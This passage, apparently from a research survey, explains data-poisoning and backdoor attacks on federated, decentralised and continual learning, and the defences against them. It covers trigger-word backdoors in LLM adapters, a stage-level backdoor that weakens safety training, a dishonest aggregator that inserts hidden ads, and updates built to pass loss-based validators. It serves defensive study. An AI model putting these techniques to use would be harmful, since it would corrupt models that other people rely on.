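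Armadillo encrypts each update and has a small committee of clients help the server decrypt only the sum. Committee members can report a client that sent them inconsistent data, but they must prove the accusation, so a malicious member can't remove honest clients. For an update with 1,000 parameters, a client needs about 1 second of computation and sends 166 KB. For 16,000 parameters, it needs about 15 seconds and sends 660 KB. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models on phones and similar devices and consider large language models out of scope.

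Researchers are still reducing this overhead. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) describes a method that limits every parameter without a separate range proof for each. The method also has clients prove that both sides of each pair used the same mask, which lets the server identify a client that lied. In *NOMAI* (2026), committees hold each gradient in secret pieces and check its length before adding it to the sum.

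### What a length limit stops

Lycklama and colleagues tested a limit on the length of client updates as a defense against model replacement. One malicious client attacked in a single round, out of 30 clients for handwritten digits and 40 for CIFAR-10. It planted a backdoor by multiplying its update by 30 or 100 when there was no limit, but all three attacks designed to work around the limit failed.

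The result was different when one malicious client took part in every round, and depended on which inputs the attacker chose. For common inputs, such as ordinary sevens that the model should read as ones, the attack's success rate stayed below 10%. For rare inputs, such as European-style sevens or photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, it reached 50% after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 on CIFAR-10. The attacker could also make common inputs rare by adding an artificial trigger.

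Lycklama and colleagues consider an attack sustained over many rounds unlikely in a large phone network, because the attacker would need to control more than 1% of the devices. That argument doesn't apply to a hospital network in which every member takes part in every round. A dishonest hospital could slowly plant a backdoor while proving in each round that its update was within the limit.

The limit also becomes less effective as the attacker controls more clients. On the digits, the backdoor for common inputs almost always failed when attackers made up at most 6.6% of the clients in each round, but it succeeded more than half the time when they made up 26.7%. Data poisoning also became more effective as the share of attackers rose. The proof shows only that the update is small, so a client that trains normally on mislabelled data can pass the check.

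Choosing the limit is also hard when the server can't see the updates. Honest updates shrink as training progresses, so a fixed limit that works early on may later allow attackers too much influence. Lycklama and colleagues have clients report the lengths of their updates openly, which reveals little about their data. The server then sets the limit at 1.5 times the median length. It doesn't have to verify the reports as long as most clients are honest, because a minority of false reports can't move the median far.

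### Trusted hardware and attestation

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps a program and its data hidden from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. If the aggregation program runs there, it can decrypt individual updates, apply Krum or compare a client's update with its earlier ones, and release only the resulting model. The operator can then use a robust aggregation rule without being able to read any update.

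Attestation gives clients evidence that the server is running this program. The processor computes a cryptographic hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published code. If the hashes match, the client encrypts its update so that only the protected program can read it.

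Attestation proves which code ran, provided that the hardware is secure and the manufacturer is trustworthy. It doesn't prove that the code is free of errors, so someone still has to examine the published program. It also doesn't show whether the clients' data were poisoned. If a clinic labels malignant moles as benign, the protected program will still average in an update trained on those labels.

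Clients could also run their training in trusted hardware that attests to which program ran. A Byzantine client could then only poison its data, because it could no longer send an arbitrary update. This would stop model replacement, but not label flipping or a data-only backdoor. Preventing those would also require a trustworthy record of where each example and label came from.

*Verifiable Integrity Claims for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that use zero-knowledge proofs or trusted hardware. It finds that methods for verifying aggregation are comparatively mature. Verifying the data appears feasible, but few systems do it, and methods for verifying the training are resource-intensive and rarely scale to modern models. Of the 14 platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed, only Huawei's lists trusted hardware among its privacy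 features.

### Differential privacy as defence and as cover

Differential privacy limits how much one client can change the outcome of training. The server clips every update and adds random noise, so that the final model would have been almost as likely without any particular client. Leaving aside a small allowance for failure, the guarantee is

probability of an outcome with the client ≤ e^ε × probability without it

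where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The outcome can be anything, including "the model contains this backdoor".

Suppose ε = 1 and the backdoor would appear with a probability of 1% if nobody attacked. One malicious client can raise this to at most 2.7%. For k malicious clients the factor is e^(kε), so three can raise it to at most about 20%, and for five the formula gives no useful limit. With ε = 8, the factor for just one client is almost 3,000. The guarantee can be a strong defence against a few clients if ε is small, but it weakens quickly as ε or the number of attackers grows.

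A defense that relies on clipping also fails if a malicious client can avoid it. With secure aggregation, the server can't clip individual updates, so it has to rely on a proof that the client clipped its update or on other parties to check. In *PRECAD* (2021), the client splits its update into two parts that each look random and sends one to each of two servers. Together, the servers check that the update was clipped, and they will almost certainly catch a client that didn't clip it.

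The noise can also help attackers, depending on who adds it. If the server adds noise after filtering, the filter still checks the original updates. But if the server isn't trusted, each client may add noise before sending its update, which makes malicious updates harder to detect.

Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters and honest updates have a length of 1 before noise is added. Each of 100 clients is supposed to add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every parameter. This noise has a length of about 0.1 × √10,000 = 10, so the server has to accept updates about ten times as long as before. Ten malicious clients leave out the noise and shift every parameter by 0.1 in a direction they have agreed on. Their updates are about as long as the honest, noisy ones and contain no unusual values.

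In the average of all 100 clients, the attackers' shift has a length of 1, and the noise from the other 90 has a length of about 0.95. The noise points in a new random direction each round, so after 100 rounds it adds up to only about 9.5, while the attackers' shift adds up to 100. Without the noise, a length limit of 1 on each client's update would have kept the attackers' total shift to 10. A filter that looks for shared directions, such as DnC, could probably still find the ten attackers.

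A client could prove that it clipped its update before adding noise, but it would also have to prove that the noise was random. Secure aggregation lets each client add less noise, because only the sum has to be protected. However, it also prevents the server from checking whether clients' updates share a direction.

Even where noise helps, it can harm honest clients. Lycklama and colleagues expect it to weaken backdoors for rare inputs by making the model less able to memorise unusual examples. Honest clients with unusual data need the model to have that ability, since a model that can't memorise a few mislabelled planes may also fail to learn a rare tumour. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) add in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* that heterogeneous data undermine differential privacy as a defence, as they do robust aggregation.

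### Can a server inspect what it can't see?

Computers can run a robust rule on encrypted or split data, so privacy doesn't completely rule out inspection, but doing this takes a lot of computation. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, explain that even comparing two hidden numbers takes a relatively large amount of computation. An ordinary program can stop at the first digit that differs, but a private one has to process every digit, since stopping early would reveal something about the numbers. Computing a median requires many such comparisons for every parameter.

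Using several servers makes this more practical. *PRoVeFL* (2026) describes a way for two servers to run Krum or the trimmed mean on encrypted updates. In *SLVR* (2025), the computing parties first set a length limit based on the median length of the hidden updates. They then go beyond the usual rules by measuring how each client's update changes the model's accuracy on other clients' private validation data. In a hospital network, this would test one centre's update on another centre's patient data without revealing either. But a backdoor could still pass, as it can with any ordinary accuracy test, and an honest hospital with unusual patients might score badly.

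These designs usually assume that the servers won't share their data with each other. Lycklama and colleagues report that organisations have struggled to arrange this, even with an outside non-profit running one of the servers. Two servers owned by the same company provide little assurance of this. Independent hospitals could more plausibly run one each, since they already have reasons not to show each other their patients' records.

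Adding checks can also weaken the privacy guarantee. Ma and colleagues' proof that Armadillo keeps updates private assumes that the server follows the protocol. They argue that earlier systems, including RoFL and ACORN-detect, claimed privacy against a malicious server without a valid proof once input checks were included. A standard technique for proving this kind of privacy needs to change certain values later, but a client's proof that its input is correct has already fixed them. They stress that this doesn't rule out a secure design.

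An operator may instead give up some privacy. In Lesaignoux and colleagues' system, the server reads every update, removes those that point in an unusual direction, and proves to outsiders that it applied the published rule. The proof hides whose updates the server removed, which also denies attackers feedback for adjusting theirs. This could suit hospitals that trust a central organisation with their updates but want evidence that it applies the same rule to every member.

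In practice, many operators have to choose between hiding clients' updates and checking them for poisoning. Seven of the 14 platforms in Chen and colleagues' survey list secure aggregation, including four of the nine from industry. Only IBM FL and Flower list both secure aggregation and a defence against poisoning, Krum, which in its ordinary form can't work on masked updates. Chen and colleagues point out that attacks using scaled-up updates often assume secure aggregation. Without it, the server can detect and reject an enormous update, but it can also examine honest clients' updates for private information.

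Even the systems that combine privacy with robust rules run only the checks that the operator chose before the round. If researchers later discover a new kind of attack, an operator that never had readable updates can't go back and search them for it.

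## Language models trained by outside contributors

Hospitals or law firms that can't pool their documents can still fine-tune a language model together through federated learning. In a newer arrangement, strangers on the internet lend computing power to train a model on public text. The organiser of this kind of project can read all the data, but has to check whether the strangers did the computation honestly.

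### Fine-tuning with small adapters

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. Sending billions of changed parameters every round would be slow, so most federated projects train only a small adapter, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). As Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain, LoRA replaces a matrix W₀ of the original parameters with

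W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

where α is a fixed scaling factor and r, the rank, is a small number. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 4, B has 4,096 rows and 4 columns, and A has 4 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 32,768 numbers, or 0.2% as many. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. Clients send only A and B, and the server averages them with FedAvg.

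An adapter for a whole model can have millions of parameters, so small shifts are still hard for distance filters to detect. The backdoor, however, takes a different form. Most of these projects do instruction tuning, which trains a model on pairs of requests and good answers. The attacker puts a trigger word in some requests and pairs them with a response of its choice, such as a refusal or an advertisement.

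### Poison spread over honest clients

A federated model can acquire a backdoor even if every client is honest. Organisations often supplement their own text with public datasets, crowd-sourced answers or logs of users' conversations, and an attacker can plant poisoned examples in any of these. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) tested this with ten honest clients that fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B to answer factual questions. The trigger was either an ordinary word, "Firstly", or a set of meaningless letter pairs.

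With 10% of the training examples poisoned, the backdoor's success rate was between 93% and nearly 100%, depending on the model, dataset and trigger. The rate exceeded 70% with only 2% of examples poisoned and levelled off at about 95% from 6%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly.

The poison was less effective when fewer clients had it. When one client accidentally trained on data that was 10% poisoned, the attack's success rate stayed below 1%. With four such clients, it exceeded 60%. Those four clients' poison made up 4% of all the data, yet it seems to have been no more effective than half as much poison spread evenly across all clients, probably because further poisoned examples add little once a client's copy of the model has learned the trigger. In the theory described earlier, corrupting whole clients does more harm than spreading the same poison thinly, but that result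 concerned the worst-case error among clients with different data. Here the clients had similar data, and the attacker needed the model to learn only one association.

Each client's poison pushes the adapter in roughly the same direction, so averaging doesn't cancel the pushes out. Zhao, Hu and Liu measured this by comparing the part of the combined update that points in the backdoor's direction with the rest. The backdoor's part rose quickly in early rounds, peaked, and then shrank, because a model that already gives the attacker's response learns nothing more from the poisoned examples. A server that began checking updates late in training would therefore find little difference between affected and clean clients.

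In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Krum and FreqFed, a filter that examines the frequency patterns in updates, kept the attack's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. Both failed above that level. These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that existing defences are fundamentally ineffective against this threat. The one-half limit could easily matter in practice, because if ten organisations download the same popular dataset and it is poisoned, the server has no clean majority to compare their updates with.

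The remaining option is to look for poison in the data, which only the clients can see. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) first tried a method designed for a single large dataset. When ten clients each ran it separately, it found only 47% to 79% of the poisoned examples, and the backdoor still succeeded 22% to 92% of the time. Each client had too few examples for the method to reliably distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones.

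In ProtegoFed, each client computes the gradient of every example, converts it into a frequency pattern, groups similar patterns, and sends the server only the centre of its main group. The server compares the centres from all clients, which helps a client whose main group is the poisoned one. The method found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. It needs most of the data to be clean overall, though not at every client. It also relies on clients to run the check and delete what it finds, so it protects only against poisoned data held by honest clients.

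### Finding malicious adapters

The server has to examine the adapters to defend against dishonest clients. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed in *FedGraph* that malicious clients' updates resemble one another more than honest updates do, because the attackers share a goal while honest clients have varied data. FoolsGold, described earlier, relies on the same pattern. FedGraph links any two clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction, then describes each client by its position in the resulting network, including how many links it has and how close it is to the other clients. It gives zero weight to clients whose positions don't fit the majority.

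The tests used ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and three models with about 7 billion parameters each. In one attack on Llama 2, a trigger made the model's answers negative in tone. The attack succeeded 92% of the time with FedAvg, 84% with FLAME and 94% with FreqFed, but never with FedGraph. On average, FedGraph classified 95.5% of clients correctly and wrongly flagged 2.3% of honest ones as malicious.

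FreqFed failed here but succeeded in the previous experiment, although fewer than half of the clients were affected in both. In the FedGraph tests, the clients had heterogeneous data and the attackers slightly enlarged their updates, and either could explain the difference. In their summary, Chen and colleagues report attack success rates below 10% with FedGraph, but their detailed results include 15% and 18% for attacks that made Llama 2 refuse requests. Attackers might also look less alike if they deliberately varied their updates, and if every client had the same poison, there would be no unusual group to find.

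Some of these attacks weren't well hidden. In one test, an attack meant to make Llama 2 answer harmful requests when a trigger was present succeeded 48% of the time with the trigger and 44% without it. The poisoned updates had weakened the model's safety training in general, which an ordinary safety test should reveal.

Biswas and colleagues studied a network with no server, in which each participant averages its adapter with those of its neighbours. One attacker among 16 participants trained its adapter to refuse any request containing a trigger word. Through averaging, honest neighbours picked up part of the backdoor and passed it on. The attack had little visible effect for about twelve rounds. Its success rate then rose sharply, and by the end it averaged 48% to 63% among the attacker's neighbours.

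Their defence, CHORUS, tests how an adapter behaves instead of comparing its parameters with those of other adapters. A participant shows the received adapter an example of a refusal and counts how often it copies the refusal, which a backdoored adapter does far more readily than a clean one. The participants that received the same adapter then vote. In a second test, they look for a refusal sentence that the adapter has memorised. In the main setting, the first test alone missed 10% of the attacker's adapters and the second alone missed 8%, but together they missed none. The attack's success rate among the attacker's neighbours fell to at most 2.2%, and the participants rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters.

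CHORUS requires an honest majority in every neighbourhood and access to individual adapters, which secure aggregation would prevent. It also tests specifically for refusals, so a backdoor that inserts an advertisement would probably require different tests, and the defender would have to guess what to test for.

### A dishonest server

The organisation that combines the adapters can also plant a backdoor. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) considers a cloud company that adds hidden advertising to a medical model, so that certain questions produce a recommendation for a particular clinic. The server can plant the backdoor by retraining the finished model just before release, after honest clients have trained it for the last time.

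The server has no client data, which makes the attack harder. When Zhu and colleagues used invented medical questions, the backdoor worked 93% of the time, but the model's score on ordinary questions fell from 7.7 to 4.7 out of 10. With a different public medical dataset, the backdoor worked only 32% of the time. With real client data, it worked 95% of the time and the score was 7.5. In their full attack, the server therefore reconstructs approximate training text from the clients' gradients. Using 5% to 20% of the gradients was enough for the backdoor to work nearly 100% of the time.

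Secure aggregation should make this reconstruction harder. Clients could also demand proof that the server computed the released model with the agreed averaging rule. Without that proof, they have to trust the server with the final model as well as with their updates.

### Covenant-72B

The usual problem in federated learning is that the organiser can't inspect the training data. In permissionless training, the organiser chooses the data, usually public web text, and can inspect them like any fixed dataset, but it can't observe the computation on contributors' machines.

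The largest example is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) and released in March 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that anyone with suitable hardware could join, and that a blockchain system rewarded useful work. At least 70 participants contributed to the training. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres in 2023.

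Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, so there were few participants. In each round, every participant trained for about 20 minutes and uploaded a heavily compressed update. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates and the system combined 16.9 of those updates. A participant whose update was included therefore had about 6% of the weight in that round, less than a hospital in a group of four would have but far more than a phone would.

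A program called a validator decides which updates to include, using a scoring system called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced it with a smaller model of 1.2 billion parameters. The validator takes a sample of training text and computes

loss score = error of the current model − error of the model after a small step along the update

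If the error falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. A useless update scores about zero, and a harmful one scores below zero. Because these scores vary a lot from round to round, the validator ranks the participants it has tested and maintains a long-term rating for each, similar to a chess rating.

A lazy participant could still download someone else's update and submit it as its own. To catch this, the validator assigns each participant its own portion of the text. It scores an update +1 if the update reduces the error more on that portion than on other text, and −1 if not, and keeps a moving average of each participant's scores. If an honest participant passes 90% of these checks, its average settles near 0.8. A copier should pass about half of them, for an average near zero. The validator multiplies this average by the rating, so the copier earns almost nothing.

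Other checks, which need less computation, test whether the participant submits on time, uses the right format and trains the current version of the model. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, each failure multiplied the participant's average by 0.75, so five failures in a row would reduce it to less than a quarter of its original value. For Covenant-72B, the system also scaled updates relative to their median length, so that no participant could dominate a round by sending a very large one. This blocks the simplest form of model replacement.

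Fake participants are also less of a threat here than in a network of phones. Each one has to train on its own assigned text, which takes real computing power, and the payment formula rewards one strong participant more than several weak ones.

### What the loss score may miss

These checks catch updates that are useless, copied or oversized, but they may miss an update that improves the model and also plants a backdoor. No one has demonstrated this on Covenant-72B. It is an inference from the design, and a toy model shows why it is plausible.

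Suppose a model has two parameters, both at zero. The error on ordinary text is (w₁ − 1)², and w₂ affects only the response to a secret trigger. An honest update of (0.10, 0) lowers the error from 1 to 0.81, so it scores 0.19. An attacker sends (0.09, 0.04), which is slightly shorter than the honest update and scores 0.17. This update looks useful and normal in size to the validator, but it also moves w₂ towards the backdoor. The check for copying also finds nothing wrong if the attacker has trained on its assigned text.

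The system used about 69% of the updates it received, so an attacker whose score was slightly below average could still take part and might even earn rewards. The backdoor would still have to survive the honest participants' training, as in any attack over many rounds.

The validator also can't test every update. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the system combined 15 updates per round but computed loss scores for only five participants. At least ten of the 15 updates were therefore included because of their senders' earlier results, without a loss test in that round. Lidin and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that malicious behaviour could go undetected.

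Because the assigned text is known, a validator could in principle run a stronger check by repeating a participant's training on that text and comparing the results. A federated server can't do this with a client's private data. If the validator checked 5% of submissions at random, an attacker that cheated in 100 rounds would have a 0.6% chance of avoiding every check. But repeating one round of Covenant-72B would take about 20 minutes on hardware like the participant's. Gauntlet also deliberately lets participants process extra data and adjust their training settings, because it rewards results. An honest participant's update might therefore not match the repeated one, and the validator couldn't easily tell whether the extra text was harmless or poisoned.

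### Pluralis-8B

Few people own eight B200 chips, but Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters from July 2026, was trained mostly on consumer graphics cards. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributors' machines helped train it on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Each machine held only one of seven consecutive groups of the model's layers, called stages. Text entered at the first stage, and each stage's output became the next stage's input.

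The three systems give outsiders different things to corrupt.

| | Federated fine-tuning | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Private to each client | Public and known | Public and known |
| What an outsider trains | An adapter for the whole model | The whole model | One of the five middle stages |
| What an outsider sends | Adapter or its update | Compressed update | Intermediate results and the stage's parameters |
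| Main protection | Comparing or testing adapters | Effect on loss | Control of admission and of key roles |

Pluralis, the company that ran the project, kept the first and last stages on its own machines. Several machines held copies of each stage. A small part of the copies' parameters was regularly averaged, and only the company's machines computed the averages. A service called the Authorizer checked contributors' hardware and connection, and that their software was unmodified, before admitting them. It issued credentials that expired quickly, so the company could remove a contributor by not renewing theirs.

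The software check matters because contributors' machines report how many examples they have processed, which determines their weight in the average, and are supposed to shut themselves down after certain errors. A modified program could misreport its count and keep running after an error. Checking software remotely is difficult when the machine's owner controls what it reports, a problem that trusted hardware tries to solve. Avraham and colleagues state that the operator has no direct way to confirm that a machine is doing its work once it has joined.

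### Checking the signals between stages

An attacker who controls a machine in the middle of such a model can corrupt the intermediate results (activations) it passes forward and the gradients it passes back, which are used to update earlier stages. The damage spreads to honest contributors' machines, so a check at the end may flag the wrong one.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), a method developed at the same company, places trusted checkpoints between the stages. Each checkpoint keeps a moving average of the signals passing through it and uses four measures of distance to compare each new signal with that average. It sets limits on these distances based on the normal variation in recent training, and bans machines that repeatedly exceed them. The averages have to start from a period when all the machines are honest.

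In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 machines, a quarter of them malicious at each stage. Without an attack, the final error was about 3.82.

| Attack | Malicious machines caught | Error without SENTINEL | Error with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 7.68 | 3.84 |
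| Random gradients | 100% | 9.60 | 3.82 |
| Gradients with all signs reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs reversed | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

SENTINEL stopped the attacks that would have ruined the model. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks it missed had limited effect, and they prove that undetected changes can move the result only by an amount proportional to the detection limit. But an error of 3.99 instead of 3.82 isn't trivial, since it corresponds to about 19% higher perplexity, the usual measure of uncertainty about the next token.

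The proof gives less assurance against backdoors, which Dolatabadi and colleagues list as a remaining threat. SENTINEL also doesn't check the averaging of parameters between copies of a stage. That step needs a robust rule such as Krum.

### A backdoor from one stage

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker who controls only one middle stage of a model can plant a backdoor. They divided Llama-3.2 1B, a small model with existing safety training, into four stages and fine-tuned it on financial conversations. The attacker controlled the second stage and saw neither the text nor the model's answers.

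Before joint training, the attacker used its own copy of the public model to find a change to that stage that made the model answer dangerous requests containing a trigger word. During joint training, it added this change in small portions. The model kept learning about finance almost as well as before. With the trigger, the model answered 94% of dangerous requests, compared with about 20% after fine-tuning without an attack. Further safety training reduced the attack's success rate only to a little over 60%. When the attacker added the whole change at the start, the same safety training removed the backdoor.

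The attacker needs to know the original model and which layers it holds, which is realistic for projects that fine-tune a public model. However, the attacker's position was unusually strong because no other participant held a copy of its stage. In a system like Pluralis-8B, each round of averaging with copies held by honest participants would dilute the attacker's change. SENTINEL's comparisons might also reveal the change, but a gradual one could be harder to detect than the false signals in the table, because the attacker's machine sends genuine outputs from altered parameters.

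### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

Some groups train language models together by exchanging text instead of model updates. In the reinforcement learning method GRPO, a model writes several answers to each question, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes those answers more likely. Participants can each generate some of the answers and share them, which takes little bandwidth.

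The attack in *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) works because the reward applies to the whole answer. Suppose half of a group's answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. GRPO subtracts the average reward, 0.5, and divides by the standard deviation, also 0.5, so every word of a correct answer counts as +1. This includes any phrase an attacker has inserted, because the program that assigns the reward checks only the format and the final result.

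One of four participants was malicious and supplied a quarter of the answers. Within about 40 training steps, the honest participants' models inserted a meaningless phrase into nearly all their mathematical answers. In another attack, the models learned to write that 2 + 2 = 5 in about 90% of relevant cases. An attack on programming tasks made more than half of the models' solutions import a software library chosen by the attacker. The attacker could add malicious code to that library after the model was in use.

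The reward has the same weakness as Gauntlet's loss score, because both measure whether a contribution is useful, and a poisoned contribution can be useful. Blagoev and colleagues therefore tested two defences that examine the full answer. One checks how probable the answer's words are under the participant's own model, which works best when everyone trains the same model. The other uses a separate language model to judge the answer. These defences stopped up to 100% of the attacks that inserted text, errors or code.

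These defenses didn't stop an attacker that submitted correct but needlessly long answers. The attack more than doubled the length of the honest models' answers, which raised the cost of running those models. Difficult questions may need long answers, so the only remedy Blagoev and colleagues found was to set a maximum length for each kind of task.

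## Making a continual learner forget

Poisoned data usually damages the ability it is supposed to teach. In continual learning, poison in the newest data can also destroy abilities the model learned from earlier, clean data. The attack does this by making the model's normal forgetting worse.

### Overpowering elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the penalty method mentioned earlier. On each new task, EWC minimises

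loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is parameter i, θᵢ* is its value after training on the old task, and λ sets how much the old task matters. The importance Fᵢ estimates how sharply the old task's loss rises when parameter i moves away from θᵢ*. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each parameter to its old value.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ. The old task's loss is θ²/2, so its optimum is 0 and F is 1. The new task's loss is (θ − a)²/2, with its optimum at a. If λF = 3, training minimises

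(θ − a)²/2 + 3θ²/2

and ends where (θ − a) + 3θ = 0, which is at θ = a/4. With honest data and a = 1, the parameter stops at 0.25 and the old task's loss is 0.031. If poisoned data move the new optimum to 4, the parameter stops at 1 and the old task's loss is 0.5, which is 16 times as high. The penalty works as designed in both cases, but it only holds the parameter to a quarter of the distance, and the attacker chooses the distance.

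Increasing λF would reduce the damage. With λF = 9, the parameter stops at a/10, so the same poison raises the old loss only to 0.08. But training on clean data would then move the parameter to 0.1 instead of 0.25, so the model would learn less of every new task.

EWC also ignores how parameters act together, because F contains only one number for each parameter. Suppose a model has 100 parameters, all at zero, and the old loss is half the square of their sum. Each entry of F is then 1. If every parameter rises by 0.1, the penalty with λ = 1 is only 0.5, but the old loss goes from 0 to 50. If half of them rise by 0.1 and half fall by 0.1, the penalty is the same and the old loss doesn't change. An attacker who can influence the direction of training can look for changes that raise the old loss much more than the penalty.

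### BrainWash

Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023), in *BrainWash*, showed that small changes to the images of one new task could make penalty-based learners forget earlier tasks. Their attacker has a copy of the model and all the data for the new task, but has no data from earlier tasks and doesn't know which penalty method the victim uses.

The attacker first reconstructs substitutes for the missing data. It adjusts the pixels of an image until the model confidently assigns it to an old class, while keeping the image fairly smooth and matching statistics that the network stored during its earlier training. It then solves a two-level optimisation problem:

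- The inner level simulates the victim's training on the new task with noise added to the images.
- The outer level chooses the noise that makes the resulting model as bad as possible on the reconstructed images, without changing any pixel by more than a limit ε.

An exact solution would require tracing each pixel's effect through a whole training run, so the attack simulates one training step at a time. The simulation also leaves out the victim's penalty, since the attacker doesn't know it. The attack has a "reckless" version and a "cautious" one, which also tries to keep the model accurate on the clean version of the new task.

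Abbasi and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes each and poisoned the last task. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.1 is about 25 of the usual 255 brightness levels. The table gives the results for EWC.

| Data for the last task | Backward transfer, ε = 0.1 | Accuracy on last task, ε = 0.1 | Backward transfer, ε = 0.3 | Accuracy on last task, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
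| Clean (no noise) | −5.2 | 68.3% | −5.2 | 68.3% |
| Random noise | −5.1 | 67.0% | −12.2 | 57.5% |
| Cautious attack | −9.5 | 58.8% | −24.7 | 42.2% |
| Reckless attack | −12.6 | 51.0% | −29.1 | 25.5% |

At the lower limit, random noise caused no extra forgetting, so the damage came from the pattern of the noise, not its size. At the higher limit, random noise did about as much harm as the reckless attack did at 0.1, though noise that strong is easier to see.

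The other four penalty methods also forgot more under attack, but by very different amounts. With ANCL, a newer method, the reckless attack lowered backward transfer from −0.1 to only −4.4 at ε = 0.1, but to −30.4 at ε = 0.3, slightly worse than EWC.

Deleting the old data did little to stop the attacker. In a separate test, the reconstructed images caused 28.8 points of forgetting, about as much as real images from the earlier tasks. A stronger penalty reduced the forgetting slightly but considerably lowered the victim's overall accuracy, the same trade-off as in the one-parameter model. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that language models updated with recent web text could be similarly vulnerable, but they tested only image classifiers.

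### Erasing one chosen task

An attacker may want a model to lose one ability and keep the rest. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, trained a small network to add noise to the new task's images. The network learned to raise the model's error on one old task while barely changing the model's outputs on the others. The attacker needs access to the model and to data from every task.

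They tested the attack on five tasks made from handwritten digits, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Poison in the fifth task lowered EWC's accuracy on the first task from 90% to 60%, while accuracy on the other four stayed above 93%. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy on the first task only to 87%. The attack was much less precise when each task consisted of different digits. Han and colleagues explain that digits share many shapes, so changing one task also affects others.

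A simpler method is to slip old-task examples with wrong labels into the new data. Liu and Ditzler (2023) tested this in *PACOL* on digits rotated differently in each of five tasks. When 5% of the training data in the last two tasks were mislabelled examples from the first, EWC's accuracy on the first task fell from 63.2% to 33.0%. However, old-task images with wrong labels may stand out in a new task's dataset.

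PACOL avoids this by altering images from the new task while keeping their correct labels. It searches for changes that make an image's gradient resemble that of a mislabelled old example, much as Bouaziz and colleagues' attack, described earlier, imitated a harmful update. This made the poison harder to find but much weaker. With 5% poison and full knowledge of the model, accuracy on the first task fell only to 55.7%. When the attacker didn't know the model's parameters or design and had to train a substitute, accuracy fell to 59.6%, and part of that small loss may be chance.

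Four outlier filters, tested on a subset of the digits, detected at most about 18% of PACOL's examples, though one of them, which measures distance from the normal data, detected up to 98% of mislabelled examples.

Liu and Ditzler also attacked a learner that trains a generator to imitate examples from its old tasks and replays the imitations. When each task was to distinguish two digits, 5% poison from PACOL lowered accuracy on the first task from 87.1% to 65.7%. Mislabelled examples lowered it to 4.3%, far below the 50% that guessing would give, because the model had learned to swap the two digits.

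### Poisoning a task without seeing the model

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker much less access in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*. The attacker can change the data for one task but never sees the model or any other task, so it can't calculate a harmful pattern. Instead, it applies an ordinary image effect, such as blur, and leaves the labels unchanged. The attacked models store no examples from earlier tasks.

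They divided CIFAR-100 into six tasks, the first with 50 classes and the others with ten each, and blurred images in the fourth task. The main victim used Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which penalises changes in the model's outputs instead of its parameters. For comparison, they trained a model on all six tasks together. The table shows accuracy on clean test images at the end of training.

| Training | First three tasks | Poisoned task | Last two tasks | Average over tasks |
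|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together, clean | 68% | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| All together, fourth task blurred | 70% | 1% | 67% | 57% |
| In sequence, clean | 31% | 62% | 70% | 49% |
| In sequence, fourth task blurred | 17% | 46% | 69% | 39% |
| In sequence, half the fourth task's classes blurred | 24% | 44% | 62% | 40% |

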